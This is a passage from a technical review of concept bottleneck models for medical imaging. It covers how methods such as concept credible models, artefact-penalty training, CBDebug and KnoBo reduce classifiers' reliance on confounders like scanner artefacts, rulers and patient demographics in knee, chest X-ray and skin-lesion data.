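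Koh and colleagues attribute the advantage to species sharing attributes. Many species have black wings, so black wings appear against many backgrounds in training, and the background predicts wing colour poorly even when it identifies the species perfectly. Knee findings offer less of this protection because there are only four grades, and bone spurs and narrowing become more common as the grade rises. A scanner used mainly for severe cases would therefore be associated with the findings as well as the grade.

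This paper's evidence for robustness comes from a test on bird images, which Koh and colleagues call a "toy experiment". They do not expect an arbitrary list of concepts to make a model more robust. They report no test on knee X-rays in which a shortcut changed between the training and test data.

### Predicting pain instead of the grade

In the knee experiments, a model succeeded if its output matched the radiologists' grade. But patients with the same grade can have very different amounts of pain. Black patients, and patients with lower incomes or less education, report more pain on average than other patients whose X-rays have the same grade. The cause might be outside the knee, such as stress, or it might be something inside the knee that the grade doesn't capture.

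In 2021 Emma Pierson, a co-author of the bottleneck paper, and her colleagues tested this with X-rays from the same initiative. They trained a convolutional network to predict the pain that patients reported in each knee on a standard questionnaire. The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* lists 2,877 patients for training and 1,295 for validation, the same numbers as in Koh and colleagues' experiment. The network also learned to predict 19 radiographic features, but its pain score did not have to depend on them.

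Black patients' pain scores were worse by 10.6 points on average. More of their knees had reached grade 2 (56%, compared with 46% overall), so some of the gap reflects more severe disease as radiologists already measure it. When Pierson and colleagues compared patients with the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points. The grade accounted for only 9% of the original gap (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%), while the network's prediction accounted for 43%, which would leave a gap of about 6 points. The grade also explained little of the pain gaps by income (16%) and education (8%), according to HealthITAnalytics' *Deep Learning Approach May Reduce Knee Pain Disparities*.

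Pierson and colleagues conclude that much of the unexplained pain comes from features of the knee that standard measures do not capture. One possible reason is that the grade was developed in the 1950s in a population that was not very diverse, as Jure Leskovec, another member of the team, points out in Stanford HAI's *A Better Measuring Stick* (2021).

A bottleneck model restricted to the accepted findings would underestimate disease in patients whose pain comes from something those findings leave out, even if its detectors agreed perfectly with radiologists and its diagnosis layer followed the textbook. This could affect treatment, because doctors use measures of severity when deciding who should have a knee replacement.

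The study does not show how much of the loss a concept list would cause, because Pierson and colleagues changed two things at once. They predicted pain instead of the grade, and they let the network use the whole image. An unrestricted network trained to reproduce the grade could miss the same features. A bottleneck model trained to predict pain from all ten findings might explain more than 9% of the gap, because a single grade discards much of the detail in those findings.

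### Could the pain model be using a confounder?

A network that predicts pain from the whole X-ray can also use a confounder. *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (Wang, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) describes how a network might learn to treat traces of a mobile scanner as a sign of severe knee disease if people who have trouble walking are more often X-rayed on one.

A more awkward possibility is that the network used signs of race in the image that were unrelated to arthritis, and predicted more pain for Black patients. The racial gap in pain would then be smaller among patients with the same predicted pain, and the network would appear to explain part of the gap without having detected anything new in the knee.

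Pierson and colleagues set aside the 1,295 validation patients before doing any analysis, and decided on the main analyses before looking at those patients' results. This protects against choosing whichever analysis looks best. The model could still have relied on a shortcut, because the validation patients came from the same study as the others.

To test the effect of the training data, Pierson and colleagues also trained one network without any Black patients and compared it with five networks trained on diverse sets of the same size. They did the same for lower-income and less-educated patients. The diverse sets always gave better predictions of pain and larger reductions in the gaps. They take this as evidence that the network needs examples from a group to learn what causes pain in that group. The result also fits the less welcome explanation, because a network that has never trained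 on Black patients can't learn to associate their images with more pain. Comparing the two knees of the same patient is a stronger test, because race, income and usually the scanner are the same for both and so can't explain why a model predicts more pain in the knee that hurts more.

### Letting a model learn findings that nobody listed

One response to an incomplete list of findings is to add a side channel of unnamed variables. Koh and colleagues saw a drawback in this, because the side channel may still carry evidence of bone spurs after a doctor corrects the bone spur score. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to fix this by modelling the named concepts and the unnamed variables as one multivariate Gaussian distribution. The model learns how the two sets vary together, so correcting a named concept also shifts the related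 unnamed variables. They report better predictions than competing models on tasks with incomplete lists, with corrections that still work. This addresses the problem of correction, but the unnamed variables could still contain a shortcut.

Wang and colleagues focus on that danger. They divide an image's contents into known concepts C, relevant but unknown concepts U, and a shortcut S. One unknown concept they cite is a "saber-sheath" trachea, a change in the shape of the windpipe. An earlier network used it to identify flare-ups of chronic obstructive lung disease, but most clinicians asked to list the relevant features would probably omit it.

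A small example shows the problem. Suppose that the true answer is Y = C + U, and that C and S are always equal in the training data. Then every formula of the form

Ŷ = (1 − t)C + U + tS

fits the training data perfectly, whatever the value of t. A common way of choosing between equally good fits, which prefers small weights, gives t = 0.5, so half of the weight that belongs to C goes to the shortcut. A bottleneck model avoids S but also loses U.

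Wang and colleagues propose two versions of a *concept credible model*, which uses C where it can and learns from the rest of the image only what C does not supply. The simpler version, CCM RES, trains a bottleneck model, then trains a second network to predict that model's error. This works in the example if U and S are unrelated. If they are correlated, S can help predict the error, so the second network may learn to use S.

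The other version, CCM EYE, trains a final layer on the known concepts and on features from an ordinary network, with a penalty on its weights:

λ(‖θₓ‖₁ + √(‖θₓ‖₁² + ‖θ_c‖₂²))

Here θ_c holds the weights on the known concepts and θₓ the weights on the unnamed features. The unnamed weights appear twice, so they are penalized more heavily. Wang and colleagues choose the largest λ that does not make the model significantly less accurate than an ordinary network on held-out data containing the same shortcut. The model therefore tends to use an unnamed feature only if it adds information that the known concepts lack.

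The argument assumes that the known concepts do not change when the shortcut changes, and that the shortcut adds no information about the diagnosis once the concepts are known. If the first assumption fails, the shortcut can enter the model through the concept scores. If the second fails, the shortcut looks like a useful unknown concept, so the penalty does not discourage its use.

In a test on birds, Wang and colleagues varied the noise in the training photographs so that its amount predicted the species. They trained the concept detectors on images without this link, to satisfy the first assumption.

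| Model | Accuracy with the shortcut present | Accuracy with the shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.7% | 55.8% |
| Bottleneck model | 71.6% | 72.8% |
| Concepts and image features, no penalty | 76.0% | 69.7% |
| CCM RES | 75.6% | 76.0% |
| CCM EYE | 76.0% | 75.2% |

Both credible models matched the ordinary network's accuracy without depending on the noise. The version with no penalty lost about six points when the noise was removed, so access to the concepts alone did not stop a model from depending on it. When Wang and colleagues trained the concept detectors on biased images as well, the credible models still did better than the others, except at the most extreme level of bias.

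The medical test was harder. Wang and colleagues trained models to detect pulmonary edema, or excess fluid in the lungs, on chest X-rays selected so that edema was much more common in men (a correlation of 0.65). They then varied the link between sex and edema in the test images, up to a complete reversal. CCM EYE did consistently better than the ordinary and bottleneck models, but every model got worse as the link reversed. Sex added information about edema that the concepts lacked, which violated the second assumption. CCM EYE's lead over the bottleneck model was larger when the test images resembled the training images, so part of it may have come from using sex as a shortcut.

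The "concepts" in this test had no names either. They were 2,048 internal values from a network trained to detect an enlarged heart, which often accompanies edema. The test therefore supports using the penalty to limit shortcuts, but provides little evidence about findings that a doctor could read or correct. Wang and colleagues accept that experts would still need to examine what the unnamed part had learned.

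Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) note in *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* that unknown concepts extracted from a pretrained network are mixed with shortcuts and can't be separated from them beforehand. Penalizing the mixture can suppress real evidence of disease along with the shortcuts.

### Adding concepts from clinical notes

Another response is to add concepts to the list. Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* for acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe lung failure that hospitals often don't record. Their model identifies past cases from hospital records rather than images. The original version took measurements such as blood pressure and urine output as input and used 14 concepts, mostly scores for the failure of particular organs.

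Narain and colleagues then added eight concepts, including pneumonia, heart failure and shadowing in both lungs. They had Llama-3, a large language model, answer yes-or-no questions about each patient's discharge summary, radiology reports and heart scans, and fed the answers directly into the diagnosis layer. Among 1,953 intensive-care patients, of whom 53% had ARDS, accuracy rose from 0.69 to 0.79. On 50 further patients with a somewhat different ethnic mix, it was 0.80, compared with 0.68 for the original model. The reported rates imply that, with the added concepts, the model identified 20 of the 21 patients with ARDS instead of 12, with nine false alarms instead of seven.

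The notes contained useful information, but the bottleneck accounted for little of the gain. Adding the same eight answers to an ordinary neural network also raised its accuracy from 0.69 to 0.79.

One of the new concepts was the language model's "overall impression of ARDS", which is close to the label itself. Narain and colleagues argue that the notes are unlikely to leak the label, because doctors wrote them independently of the labelling. However, the clinician who labelled the patients used notes, radiology reports and heart scans, so a discharge summary that mentions ARDS could have influenced both the concept and the label. Such leakage can't fully explain the results, since adding the pneumonia concept alone gave an accuracy of 0.76, higher than the 0.73 from adding the ARDS impression alone.

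Narain and colleagues also report that the longer list reduces leakage and reliance on shortcuts. Part of their evidence is that the predictions contained more information about the true labels, which is expected of any more accurate model. On a more specific measure, the concept scores contained less surplus information about one another, but their surplus information about the diagnosis hardly changed. The 50 further patients did not provide a test in which the shortcut was reversed.

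Llama-3 sometimes labelled the new concepts wrongly. For one patient without ARDS, it marked both pneumonia and ARDS as present from the notes, and the model changed a correct answer to a false alarm. Setting the ARDS concept back to "no" restored the correct answer. Where Narain and colleagues had expert labels for pneumonia, Llama-3 found 97% of the cases, but only 56% of the patients it marked as having pneumonia had it. Pneumonia was still the most useful of the added concepts, and may have worked partly as a general sign of lung trouble.

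## Skin-lesion classifiers whose artefact concepts are removed by rule

Developers usually add a concept to a model because the diagnosis should depend on it. Some skin-lesion classifiers also have concepts for things that should not affect the diagnosis, such as a ruler, so that a rule can exclude them. Skin images suit this approach because their artefacts are common and mostly easy to name. Doctors photograph lesions through a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier held against the skin. Its round field of view can leave dark corners in the picture, and air can get trapped under the lens. Many images also show hairs, rulers or ink.

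### Diagnosing melanoma with the lesion covered

*(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets* (Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues, 2019) tested how well a network could recognise melanoma without seeing the lesion. It used 872 images from a teaching atlas and 2,594 from the ISIC Archive, a public collection from clinics in several countries.

The researchers removed evidence about the lesion from the images in stages, and trained and tested a network on each version. They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline, then hid the outline behind a black rectangle. Finally, they enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 × 250 pixels in a 299 × 299 image, so that its size would no longer reveal the lesion's size.

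*Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the network reached an AUROC of about 0.73 even with the lesion fully covered. In an earlier study, 157 German dermatologists scored 0.67 on 100 uncovered images. The comparison is loose, because the dermatologists judged different images and hadn't trained on the same collection. But networks trained on ISIC images and tested on the atlas showed the same pattern, with lower performance.

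Artefacts may not account for all of the 0.73. The rectangle was larger than the minimum for very large lesions, so it could still reveal the size of some lesions, and the surrounding skin may show real risk factors such as sun damage. As with the chest X-rays whose lungs were blanked out, the result also doesn't show that a network relies on the surroundings when it can see the lesion.

Bissoto and colleagues then gave the network maps of five features that dermatologists look for, such as streaks and globules, along with the full image. Its performance did not improve. A network that receives both the features and the whole image can ignore the features, which is a reason to make the diagnosis depend on them. *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (2020) reports that networks given the lesion's shape were no more accurate than networks trained on images with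 the lesion hidden.

An artefact can dominate a network's diagnosis even when the lesion is visible. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, drew a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, on 20% of the melanoma images in a set of 25,331 images of eight lesion types. A standard network trained on this set classified 87% of ordinary test images correctly. When they added the circle to every test image, the network classified 28% correctly, and the share of other lesions it called melanoma rose from 2% to 85%. They also found that networks trained on the unaltered images used rulers and coloured plasters to classify lesions, and that the plasters appeared only beside ordinary moles.

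### Turning an artefact into a concept

Yan and colleagues designed a method that finds artefacts a network uses and gives each one a concept score. The method then trains the diagnosis layer not to depend on the scores a person marked.

Artefacts are found by first computing a saliency map for each image in a sample of the training set. A Fourier transform expresses each map as a sum of wave patterns, and the result is joined to the image. A clustering algorithm then groups similar examples, and a person names what the images in each group have in common. On 37,648 images from the 2019 and 2020 ISIC collections, the groups suggested that a network often predicted melanoma from dark corners, dark borders, hairs and air pockets, and benign lesions from dark borders or rulers. The method also found surgical markings in a synthetic test dataset where they appeared only with melanoma.

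In the 2019 images alone, Pahde and colleagues describe rulers beside malignant lesions, so the same artefact can be associated with malignant lesions in one dataset and benign lesions in another. A rule that makes the model ignore rulers works in both cases.

The next step gives each artefact and clinical finding a *concept activation vector*, a direction in the network's feature space that corresponds to the concept. Let h be the list of numbers that the network computes from an image just before it classifies it. Yan and colleagues collect 70 images that show a concept and 70 that don't, then fit a linear classifier that separates the two groups by their values of h. The vector w_j for concept j is perpendicular to the boundary between the groups. The concept's score for a new image measures how far h extends in that direction:

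s_j = ⟨h, w_j⟩ / ‖w_j‖²

They did this for 12 clinical concepts, such as "irregular streaks" and "blue-whitish veil", and for the five artefacts. The method needs much less labelling than the knee model of Koh and colleagues, which needed a score for every finding in every training image.

A "logic layer" then replaces the network's original classifier. It gives each concept an importance weight, multiplies the concept's score by that weight, and passes the results through two linear layers. To produce a readable rule, the method rounds the scores and weights to 0 or 1 and keeps the concepts whose weight is 1. The rule is therefore only a simplified description of a small neural network, whereas the weights of a linear diagnosis layer give its exact calculation.

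### The penalty on irrelevant concepts

A user can see from the rule that the model relies on, say, dark corners, and mark that concept as irrelevant. Yan and colleagues then train the model to minimise

L_CE(y, ŷ) + λ₁(α‖w‖₁ + (1 − α)‖w‖₂²) + λ₂ Σ_b Σ_d (H_bd · ∂(Σ_k ŷ_bk)/∂s_bd)²

L_CE is the usual error in the diagnosis. The middle term keeps the layer's weights w small and encourages it to use few concepts. The last term is the penalty, where b is an image, d a concept and k a class. H_bd is 1 if the user has marked concept d as irrelevant for image b, and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the model's output would change if that concept's score changed slightly and the other scores stayed the same. Multiplying it by H_bd restricts the penalty to marked concepts. A single instruction, such as "never focus on rulers", sets H to 1 for rulers in every image, so the user doesn't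 have to mark each image separately.

They penalise this derivative because the importance weights proved unreliable. When they penalised the weights instead, the model kept using rulers.

The outputs ŷ in the formula can't be probabilities, because probabilities always add up to 1 and the derivative of their sum would be zero. If they are raw class scores, the formula still doesn't penalise a concept that raises the melanoma score by exactly as much as it lowers the benign score.

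### Results on ConfDerm

To test the method, Yan and colleagues built ConfDerm, a set of 3,576 real images in five subsets. In each subset, every training image of one class shows a particular artefact. In one subset, for example, all the benign training images have dark borders, but none of the benign test images do. The melanoma images in both the training and test sets are a random mixture of images with and without dark borders. This is less severe than a full reversed-confounder test, in which every test image of the other class would also show the artefact.

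The table gives accuracy over both classes, averaged over five runs. The middle column is for a model that diagnoses from the 17 concept scores without any instruction to ignore the artefact.

| Artefact, and the class that shows it in training | Ordinary network | Concept scores only | Logic layer with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners, melanoma | 60.9% | 59.4% | 83.2% |
| Dark borders, benign | 72.1% | 73.4% | 75.9% |
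| Rulers, benign | 77.9% | 77.9% | 80.4% |
| Hairs, benign | 64.3% | 64.3% | 74.9% |
| Air pockets, melanoma | 60.6% | 60.4% | 62.2% |

Diagnosing from named concepts did almost nothing by itself to stop the model from relying on artefacts, because the artefacts were among those concepts. The model used them until someone marked them as irrelevant.

The penalty helped most with dark corners. In that subset, the ordinary network recognised 23.5% of melanomas and the corrected model recognised 85.0%. Since the two classes are the same size, the overall figures imply that accuracy on benign lesions fell from about 98% to about 81%. That is a reasonable trade-off for a cancer test, and some of the original 98% came from the shortcut, because the network tended to classify lesions as benign when the image had no dark corners.

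The other gains are less convincing. The improvement for rulers was 2.5 points, but results varied by more than 6 points between runs. For air pockets it was under two points, which Yan and colleagues attribute to air pockets being a weak confounder, but the corrected model was still right only 62% of the time. They don't report how well a network does when trained on images without the artefact, so the remaining errors could come from the shortcut or from a small and difficult dataset.

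The logic layer was not responsible for the robustness either. On the dark-corner images, an ordinary two-layer network with the same penalty scored 83.1%, practically the same as the model with the logic layer. A linear layer with the penalty scored 47.1%, worse than guessing. Yan and colleagues do not explain the linear layer's low score. One possible explanation is the gap in the formula, which lets a linear layer keep using a concept without penalty by giving it equal and opposite weights for the two classes.

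They also tested the method on skin tone by taking a network trained mostly on lighter skin, marking "dark skin" as an irrelevant concept, and evaluating the network on a different image collection. AUROC for the darkest skin rose from 0.58 to 0.60, a small gain given the variation between runs. Part of the problem was a shortage of training images of dark skin, which marking the concept as irrelevant doesn't fix.

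### Artefacts in the clinical scores

The penalty controls how the diagnosis depends on the score called "dark corner". A dark corner in the image can still affect the other 16 scores. Suppose that adding one changes the network's features h by an amount δ. To a first approximation, the output for a class then changes by

Σ_j (∂ŷ/∂s_j) · ⟨δ, w_j⟩ / ‖w_j‖²

The penalty reduces only the term in which j is "dark corner". For the whole sum to be zero, either the other terms must cancel out or each clinical concept that the model uses must have a direction perpendicular to δ, and the method ensures neither. If many of the example images for "irregular streaks" had dark corners, the vector for streaks would also point partly towards dark corners. Pahde and colleagues list such overlap between concept directions as a limit of these methods, and suggest that the colours of a suspicious lesion may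 overlap with natural variation in skin tone.

These traces can't have been decisive in the dark-corner subset, because a model that still depended on them could not have recognised 85% of the melanomas there. The clinical scores are also a concern, because their detectors were right only 62.5% to 77.5% of the time on test images from the collection that supplied the clinical concepts, while the five artefact detectors were right every time. Accuracy was lowest for "irregular streaks", one of the signs of melanoma. When a score matches its named feature this poorly, something else in the image must be influencing it, which could include an artefact or other information about the diagnosis.

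A simpler approach is to edit an artefact's weight directly and then normalise the weights. On the dark-corner images, this gave 57.2% accuracy with a linear layer and 54.9% with the logic layer, both below the uncorrected network's 60.9%. Yan and colleagues note that such edits also worsen performance on benign lesions.

Pahde and colleagues found similar limits when they changed a network's features instead of its diagnosis layer. In images that seemed to contain their black circle, they subtracted the circle's concept direction from the features, without retraining. Accuracy was then 60% on images with the circle, against 87% on ordinary images. They point out that such an edit removes a bad strategy but does not let the network learn a better one. It can also remove useful information that lies in the same direction. When they removed the direction for artificially increased brightness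 from a chest X-ray network, its accuracy on ordinary images dropped sharply.

### Retraining after removal

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, start from the same two problems. After someone deletes an unwanted concept, the remaining concepts may still carry its information, and a model that relied heavily on the deleted concept may have learned little else. Retraining on the same images can restore the shortcut through other concepts. In a test with bird photographs, a model used background concepts such as "beach" and "forest" to tell water birds from land birds. After users removed the background concepts and the model was retrained in the ordinary way, "water" and "bamboo" were among its main concepts.

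Their method, CBDebug, changes the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. It uses the scores of the deleted concepts to estimate how strongly the shortcut is present in each image. Call these scores v and the image's label y. The method makes a second copy of the data in which it shuffles the labels at random, which breaks any link between v and y. It then trains a classifier to estimate the probability η(y, v) that a given pair came from the shuffled copy, and gives each image the weight

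u = η(y, v) / (1 − η(y, v))

Pairs that are rare in the real data but common in the shuffled copy get large weights. In the bird data, 1,057 water birds appeared over water and only 56 over land. For one user's choices, the images over water got an average weight of 0.6 and those over land 7.1, so each of the rare images counted about twelve times as much on average.

A few heavily weighted images can make training unstable, so CBDebug also alters the images that fit the shortcut. For models with text-based concepts, it blends each of these images with a picture of a deleted concept and keeps the original image's label. For example, a photo of a water bird over water might get a faint overlay of bamboo.

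In the experiments below, the language model GPT-3.5-turbo selected the concepts to delete. The bird column shows the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. The skin-lesion column shows how well the classifier separated malignant from benign lesions in test sets designed to expose reliance on seven artefacts, including rulers, ink and dark corners.

| Version of the model | Birds, worst group | Skin lesions, AUROC |
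|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 0.39 |
| Concepts deleted | 2.5% | 0.42 |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 38.0% | 0.38 |
| Deleted, then retraining with weights | 61.9% | 0.53 |
| Deleted, then retraining with blended images | 32.9% | 0.19 |
| CBDebug (weights and blended images) | 58.3% | 0.58 |

The original skin model did worse than chance, and deleting concepts barely changed this. CBDebug raised the model above chance, to 0.58, which is still far too low for a diagnostic test. The result also varied considerably across the three runs (standard deviation 0.12). Blending alone made the model much worse, perhaps because computer-generated pictures of textures do not belong in medical images. Enouen and Galhotra had already reduced blending on skin images for that reason.

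The list of concepts may explain part of the poor result. It contained eight clinical findings and a set of general textures, such as "bubbly" and "stained", but no concept called "ruler". The language model could only delete textures that happened to track the artefacts. CBDebug also retrained only the final linear layer here, which could reduce the weight on a concept score contaminated by an artefact but could not clean the score itself. *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention*, an earlier version of the work, states that deleting concepts is not enough when the concept detector is incomplete or mixes concepts together.

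### Whether people notice the artefact

Both methods depend on someone recognising that a concept is irrelevant. Enouen and Galhotra asked six computer science students to do this for photographs of birds and of cats and dogs. When the students saw image patches that activated each concept, pairs of students agreed on 98% of the choices for birds and 82% for cats and dogs. When the concepts were described in words instead, agreement fell to 51% and 45%. No dermatologist took part, and nobody reviewed the skin concepts.

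Whether a person notices an artefact also depends on the tool used to look for it. Pahde and colleagues found the black circle, which is always in the same place, by clustering saliency maps. This did not reveal rulers, which can lie anywhere in the picture, but clustering the network's internal values did. Yan and colleagues add the image itself to each map, partly to reduce this dependence on position. The same clustering easily exposed an artificial shift in brightness on chest X-rays. Examining what individual units of the network respond to did not expose it, because the shift is hard to see in example images. A shortcut that affects half of a class may not stand out, since it has become the network's normal behaviour.

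Once someone has noticed an artefact, a concept vector can help find more examples of it. Pahde and colleagues ranked skin images by their "ruler" score and found rulers that earlier annotators had missed.

People who correct a model during development have time to study it, but a doctor using the finished model sees one patient at a time. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians detect a biased model. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive lung disease. The clinicians also saw AI predictions, some of them from deliberately biased models, including one that favoured pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. A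 randomly chosen half of the clinicians also saw a saliency map for each prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a biased model reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without saliency maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians did not reliably reject a prediction when its map highlighted the wrong part of the X-ray. A named concept such as "dark corner" might be easier to question than a coloured patch, but the study did not test explanations that name concepts.

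## Concepts drawn from medical texts and tested with reversed confounders

The skin-lesion methods work only after someone has recognised an artefact and marked it for removal. In *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) present KnoBo ("knowledge-enhanced bottlenecks"), a model that works without anyone having to name the confounder. It starts from a list of findings that the medical literature links to disease. They tested it on ten sets of X-rays and skin images in which the confounder's link to the diagnosis reverses between training and testing. This is a more direct test of whether medical knowledge reduces reliance on confounders than any described so far.

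Yang and colleagues argue that image networks lack a suitable *prior* for medical images, meaning helpful assumptions built into a model before it learns from data. They passed images through an untrained vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, and trained a linear classifier on the output. On ordinary photographs, the classifier averaged 30.7% accuracy, compared with 16.0% for one that used raw pixels. On X-rays, its accuracy was 50.6%, below the 53.2% from raw pixels. This suggests that the architecture suits photographs better than X-rays, but it doesn't explain shortcuts, since the ordinary network in Koh and colleagues' bird experiment relied heavily on backgrounds in photographs.

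### Writing the list of findings

KnoBo's list of concepts begins with disease names. For each name, a keyword search retrieves ten passages from 5.5 million articles in PubMed, a database of medical research, and the language model GPT-4 turns them into yes-or-no questions such as "Is there lung opacity?" Yang and colleagues instruct GPT-4 to write only questions that can be answered from an image, to leave out the name of the disease, and to cite the sentence each question is based on so that a doctor can check it. The new questions become search terms for more passages, and the cycle repeats until there are about 200 questions. Yang and colleagues keep the 150 whose detectors are most accurate. They made one list for X-rays and one for skin lesions.

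Two medical students rated 30 randomly chosen concepts from each list on a scale from 1 to 4. The X-ray concepts averaged 3.70 for relevance to diagnosis, and the skin concepts averaged 3.83. The students were less sure that they could verify the concepts in an image, with averages of 2.77 for the X-ray concepts and 3.20 for the skin concepts.

The ban on disease names does not exclude synonyms. GPT-4 drew one of the X-ray questions, "Is there lung collapse?", from a passage about atelectasis, which means the collapse of part or all of a lung. In three of the five X-ray tests, the model must distinguish atelectasis from another condition. A detector for "lung collapse" is therefore close to a detector for the diagnosis, trained on different data.

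### Training a detector for each finding

KnoBo does not learn its concept detectors from the confounded images. For X-rays, it learns them from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest images with radiologists' reports. Yang and colleagues select 2,000 reports for each concept, half because their wording is close to the concept and half at random. A smaller language model, Flan-T5-XXL, reads each report and decides whether it implies that the finding is present. Its answers serve as labels for the matching images, and each detector is a logistic regression:

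g_c(x) = σ(x · W_c)

Here x is the list of features that a fixed image network computes from the image, W_c holds the detector's weights for concept c, and σ converts the result into a probability. The image network is a CLIP-type model that Yang and colleagues had trained on the same collection.

The researchers had no comparable collection of skin images with written reports, so they used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to write captions for 56,590 images from the ISIC archive. The skin detectors therefore learn to reproduce one AI model's descriptions. If GPT-4V tended to report a finding when an image contained a particular artefact, the detectors could learn to do the same.

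### A penalty on weights with the wrong sign

The diagnosis layer computes a weighted sum of the 150 concept scores. Before training it, Yang and colleagues have a language model decide whether each concept should count for (+1) or against (−1) each class. These signs form a table, W_prior, and training penalises weights that differ from it:

L_prior = (1 / (N · N_C)) · ‖tanh(W) − W_prior‖₁

N is the number of classes, N_C the number of concepts, and W the table of weights. The tanh function maps each weight to a value between −1 and 1, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. Training minimises the sum of this penalty and the usual error in the diagnosis.

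Suppose the class is "malignant" and the two concepts are "asymmetric shape", with an expected sign of +1, and "uniform colour", with −1. The confounded images produce weights of 1.5 and 0.5, perhaps because most of the malignant lesions came from a hospital whose camera makes colours look more uniform. The first weight adds |0.91 − 1| = 0.09 to the sum. The second has the wrong sign and adds |0.46 + 1| = 1.46, so the average penalty is about 0.78. Changing the second weight to −0.5 would reduce its contribution to 0.54.

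W_prior contains no zeros, so the penalty treats every concept as relevant. A weight of zero adds 1 to the sum, and the penalty keeps falling as a weight grows in the expected direction. This also encourages the model to rely on every concept, including those with poor detectors. If the detector for "asymmetric shape" responded partly to one hospital's camera, the penalty would still favour a large positive weight on its score.

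### Ten tests with the confounder reversed

Each test has two classes. In the training images, all examples of one class come from one group of patients and all examples of the other come from a second group. For instance, every patient with atelectasis might be a man and every patient with an effusion (fluid around the lungs) a woman. The test images have the opposite pairing.

For X-rays, the confounders are sex, age (30 or under versus 60 or over), position (standing or lying down), race (white or Black) and source dataset (NIH or CheXpert). In the age and race tests, the model predicts whether the X-ray shows any abnormality, and in the other three it predicts whether the X-ray shows atelectasis or an effusion. For skin images, the confounders are sex, age, the lesion's location on the body, skin colour and hospital (Barcelona or Vienna), and the model always predicts whether the lesion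 is benign or malignant. The training sets have between 1,800 and 5,000 images and the test sets between 260 and 1,000.

Because the pairing is perfect, nothing in these training images favors the disease over the confounder as a basis for prediction. The information needed to distinguish them has to come from elsewhere, such as the reports used to train the detectors. Few real datasets are as extreme, but some come close. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens describe a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which almost all the positive images came from a single source and the negative ones from other hospitals.

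On X-rays, a vision transformer that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on the confounded images averaged 96.7% accuracy when the pairing stayed the same and 17.0% when it was reversed. KnoBo's average fell from 89.7% to 58.8%. On skin lesions, the transformer's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 47.6%, and KnoBo's from 86.0% to 70.5%. KnoBo's reported average of 70.5% may be slightly too low, because its five individual results on the reversed skin tests average 71.9%.

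The abstract states that KnoBo outperforms fine-tuned models by 32.4%. This is a gain in percentage points, averaged from the differences in reversed accuracy on X-rays (41.8) and skin lesions (22.9). KnoBo's reversed accuracy was more than three times the transformer's on X-rays and about one and a half times the transformer's on skin lesions.

KnoBo was less accurate than the transformer when the pairing stayed the same, by 7.0 points on X-rays and 9.6 on skin lesions. This matters little because the confounder had made those images easy to classify. Ten other datasets, which Yang and colleagues split at random without adding a confounder, give a fairer comparison. KnoBo averaged 73.1% on the X-ray datasets, better than the transformer's 70.2%, although the best competing model reached 74.7%. On the skin datasets it averaged 78.1%, compared with 84.3% for the transformer. Yang and colleagues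 attribute this gap to the machine-written captions. Some of the transformer's lead could also come from natural shortcuts.

### Tests in which KnoBo still follows the confounder

The average accuracy of 58.8% on X-rays is not much above the 50% expected from guessing, since the two classes are the same size in every test set. The individual results also vary widely.

| Images and confounder | Transformer, pairing reversed | KnoBo, same pairing | KnoBo, pairing reversed |
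|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray, sex | 30.9% | 88.6% | 78.6% |
| X-ray, age | 3.2% | 88.8% | 38.8% |
| X-ray, position | 2.7% | 95.7% | 45.3% |
| X-ray, race | 48.2% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| X-ray, collection | 0.1% | 91.6% | 52.3% |
| Skin, sex | 69.0% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Skin, age | 61.3% | 88.0% | 67.7% |
| Skin, body site | 38.3% | 80.7% | 58.8% |
| Skin, colour | 59.2% | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| Skin, hospital | 10.0% | 88.2% | 77.5% |

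On X-rays, KnoBo largely withstood the reversal of sex and race, but not of age, position or collection. With 500 test images, its 38.8% accuracy under the age confounder is clearly worse than chance, so the patient's age must still have been biasing its diagnoses toward the wrong answer. The results for position and collection are too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. They don't mean that the models ignored the confounder, because the same two models were right more than 90% of the time when the confounder stayed paired with the same diagnosis.

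The diagnosis layer receives only concept scores, so the confounder must have reached it through them. Patients who have to lie down for an X-ray tend to be sicker, so position probably predicts many findings in MIMIC-CXR as well, and some detectors trained on that dataset could have learned it as a shortcut.

A detector can also work correctly and still reveal the confounder. The heart looks larger on the front-to-back films taken of patients who can't stand, and older people are more likely to have a heart or aorta that really is enlarged. The diagnosis layer could combine several such scores into a good guess at a patient's position or age. The accuracies alone cannot show which explanation is right.

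### How much of the gain comes from medical knowledge

KnoBo differs from the fine-tuned transformer in several ways. Yang and colleagues also tested models that share some of KnoBo's features. All the transformer-based ones start from an image network trained on the same reports or captions.

| Model | X-rays, pairing reversed | X-rays, no planted confounder | Skin, pairing reversed | Skin, no planted confounder |
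|---|---|---|---|---|
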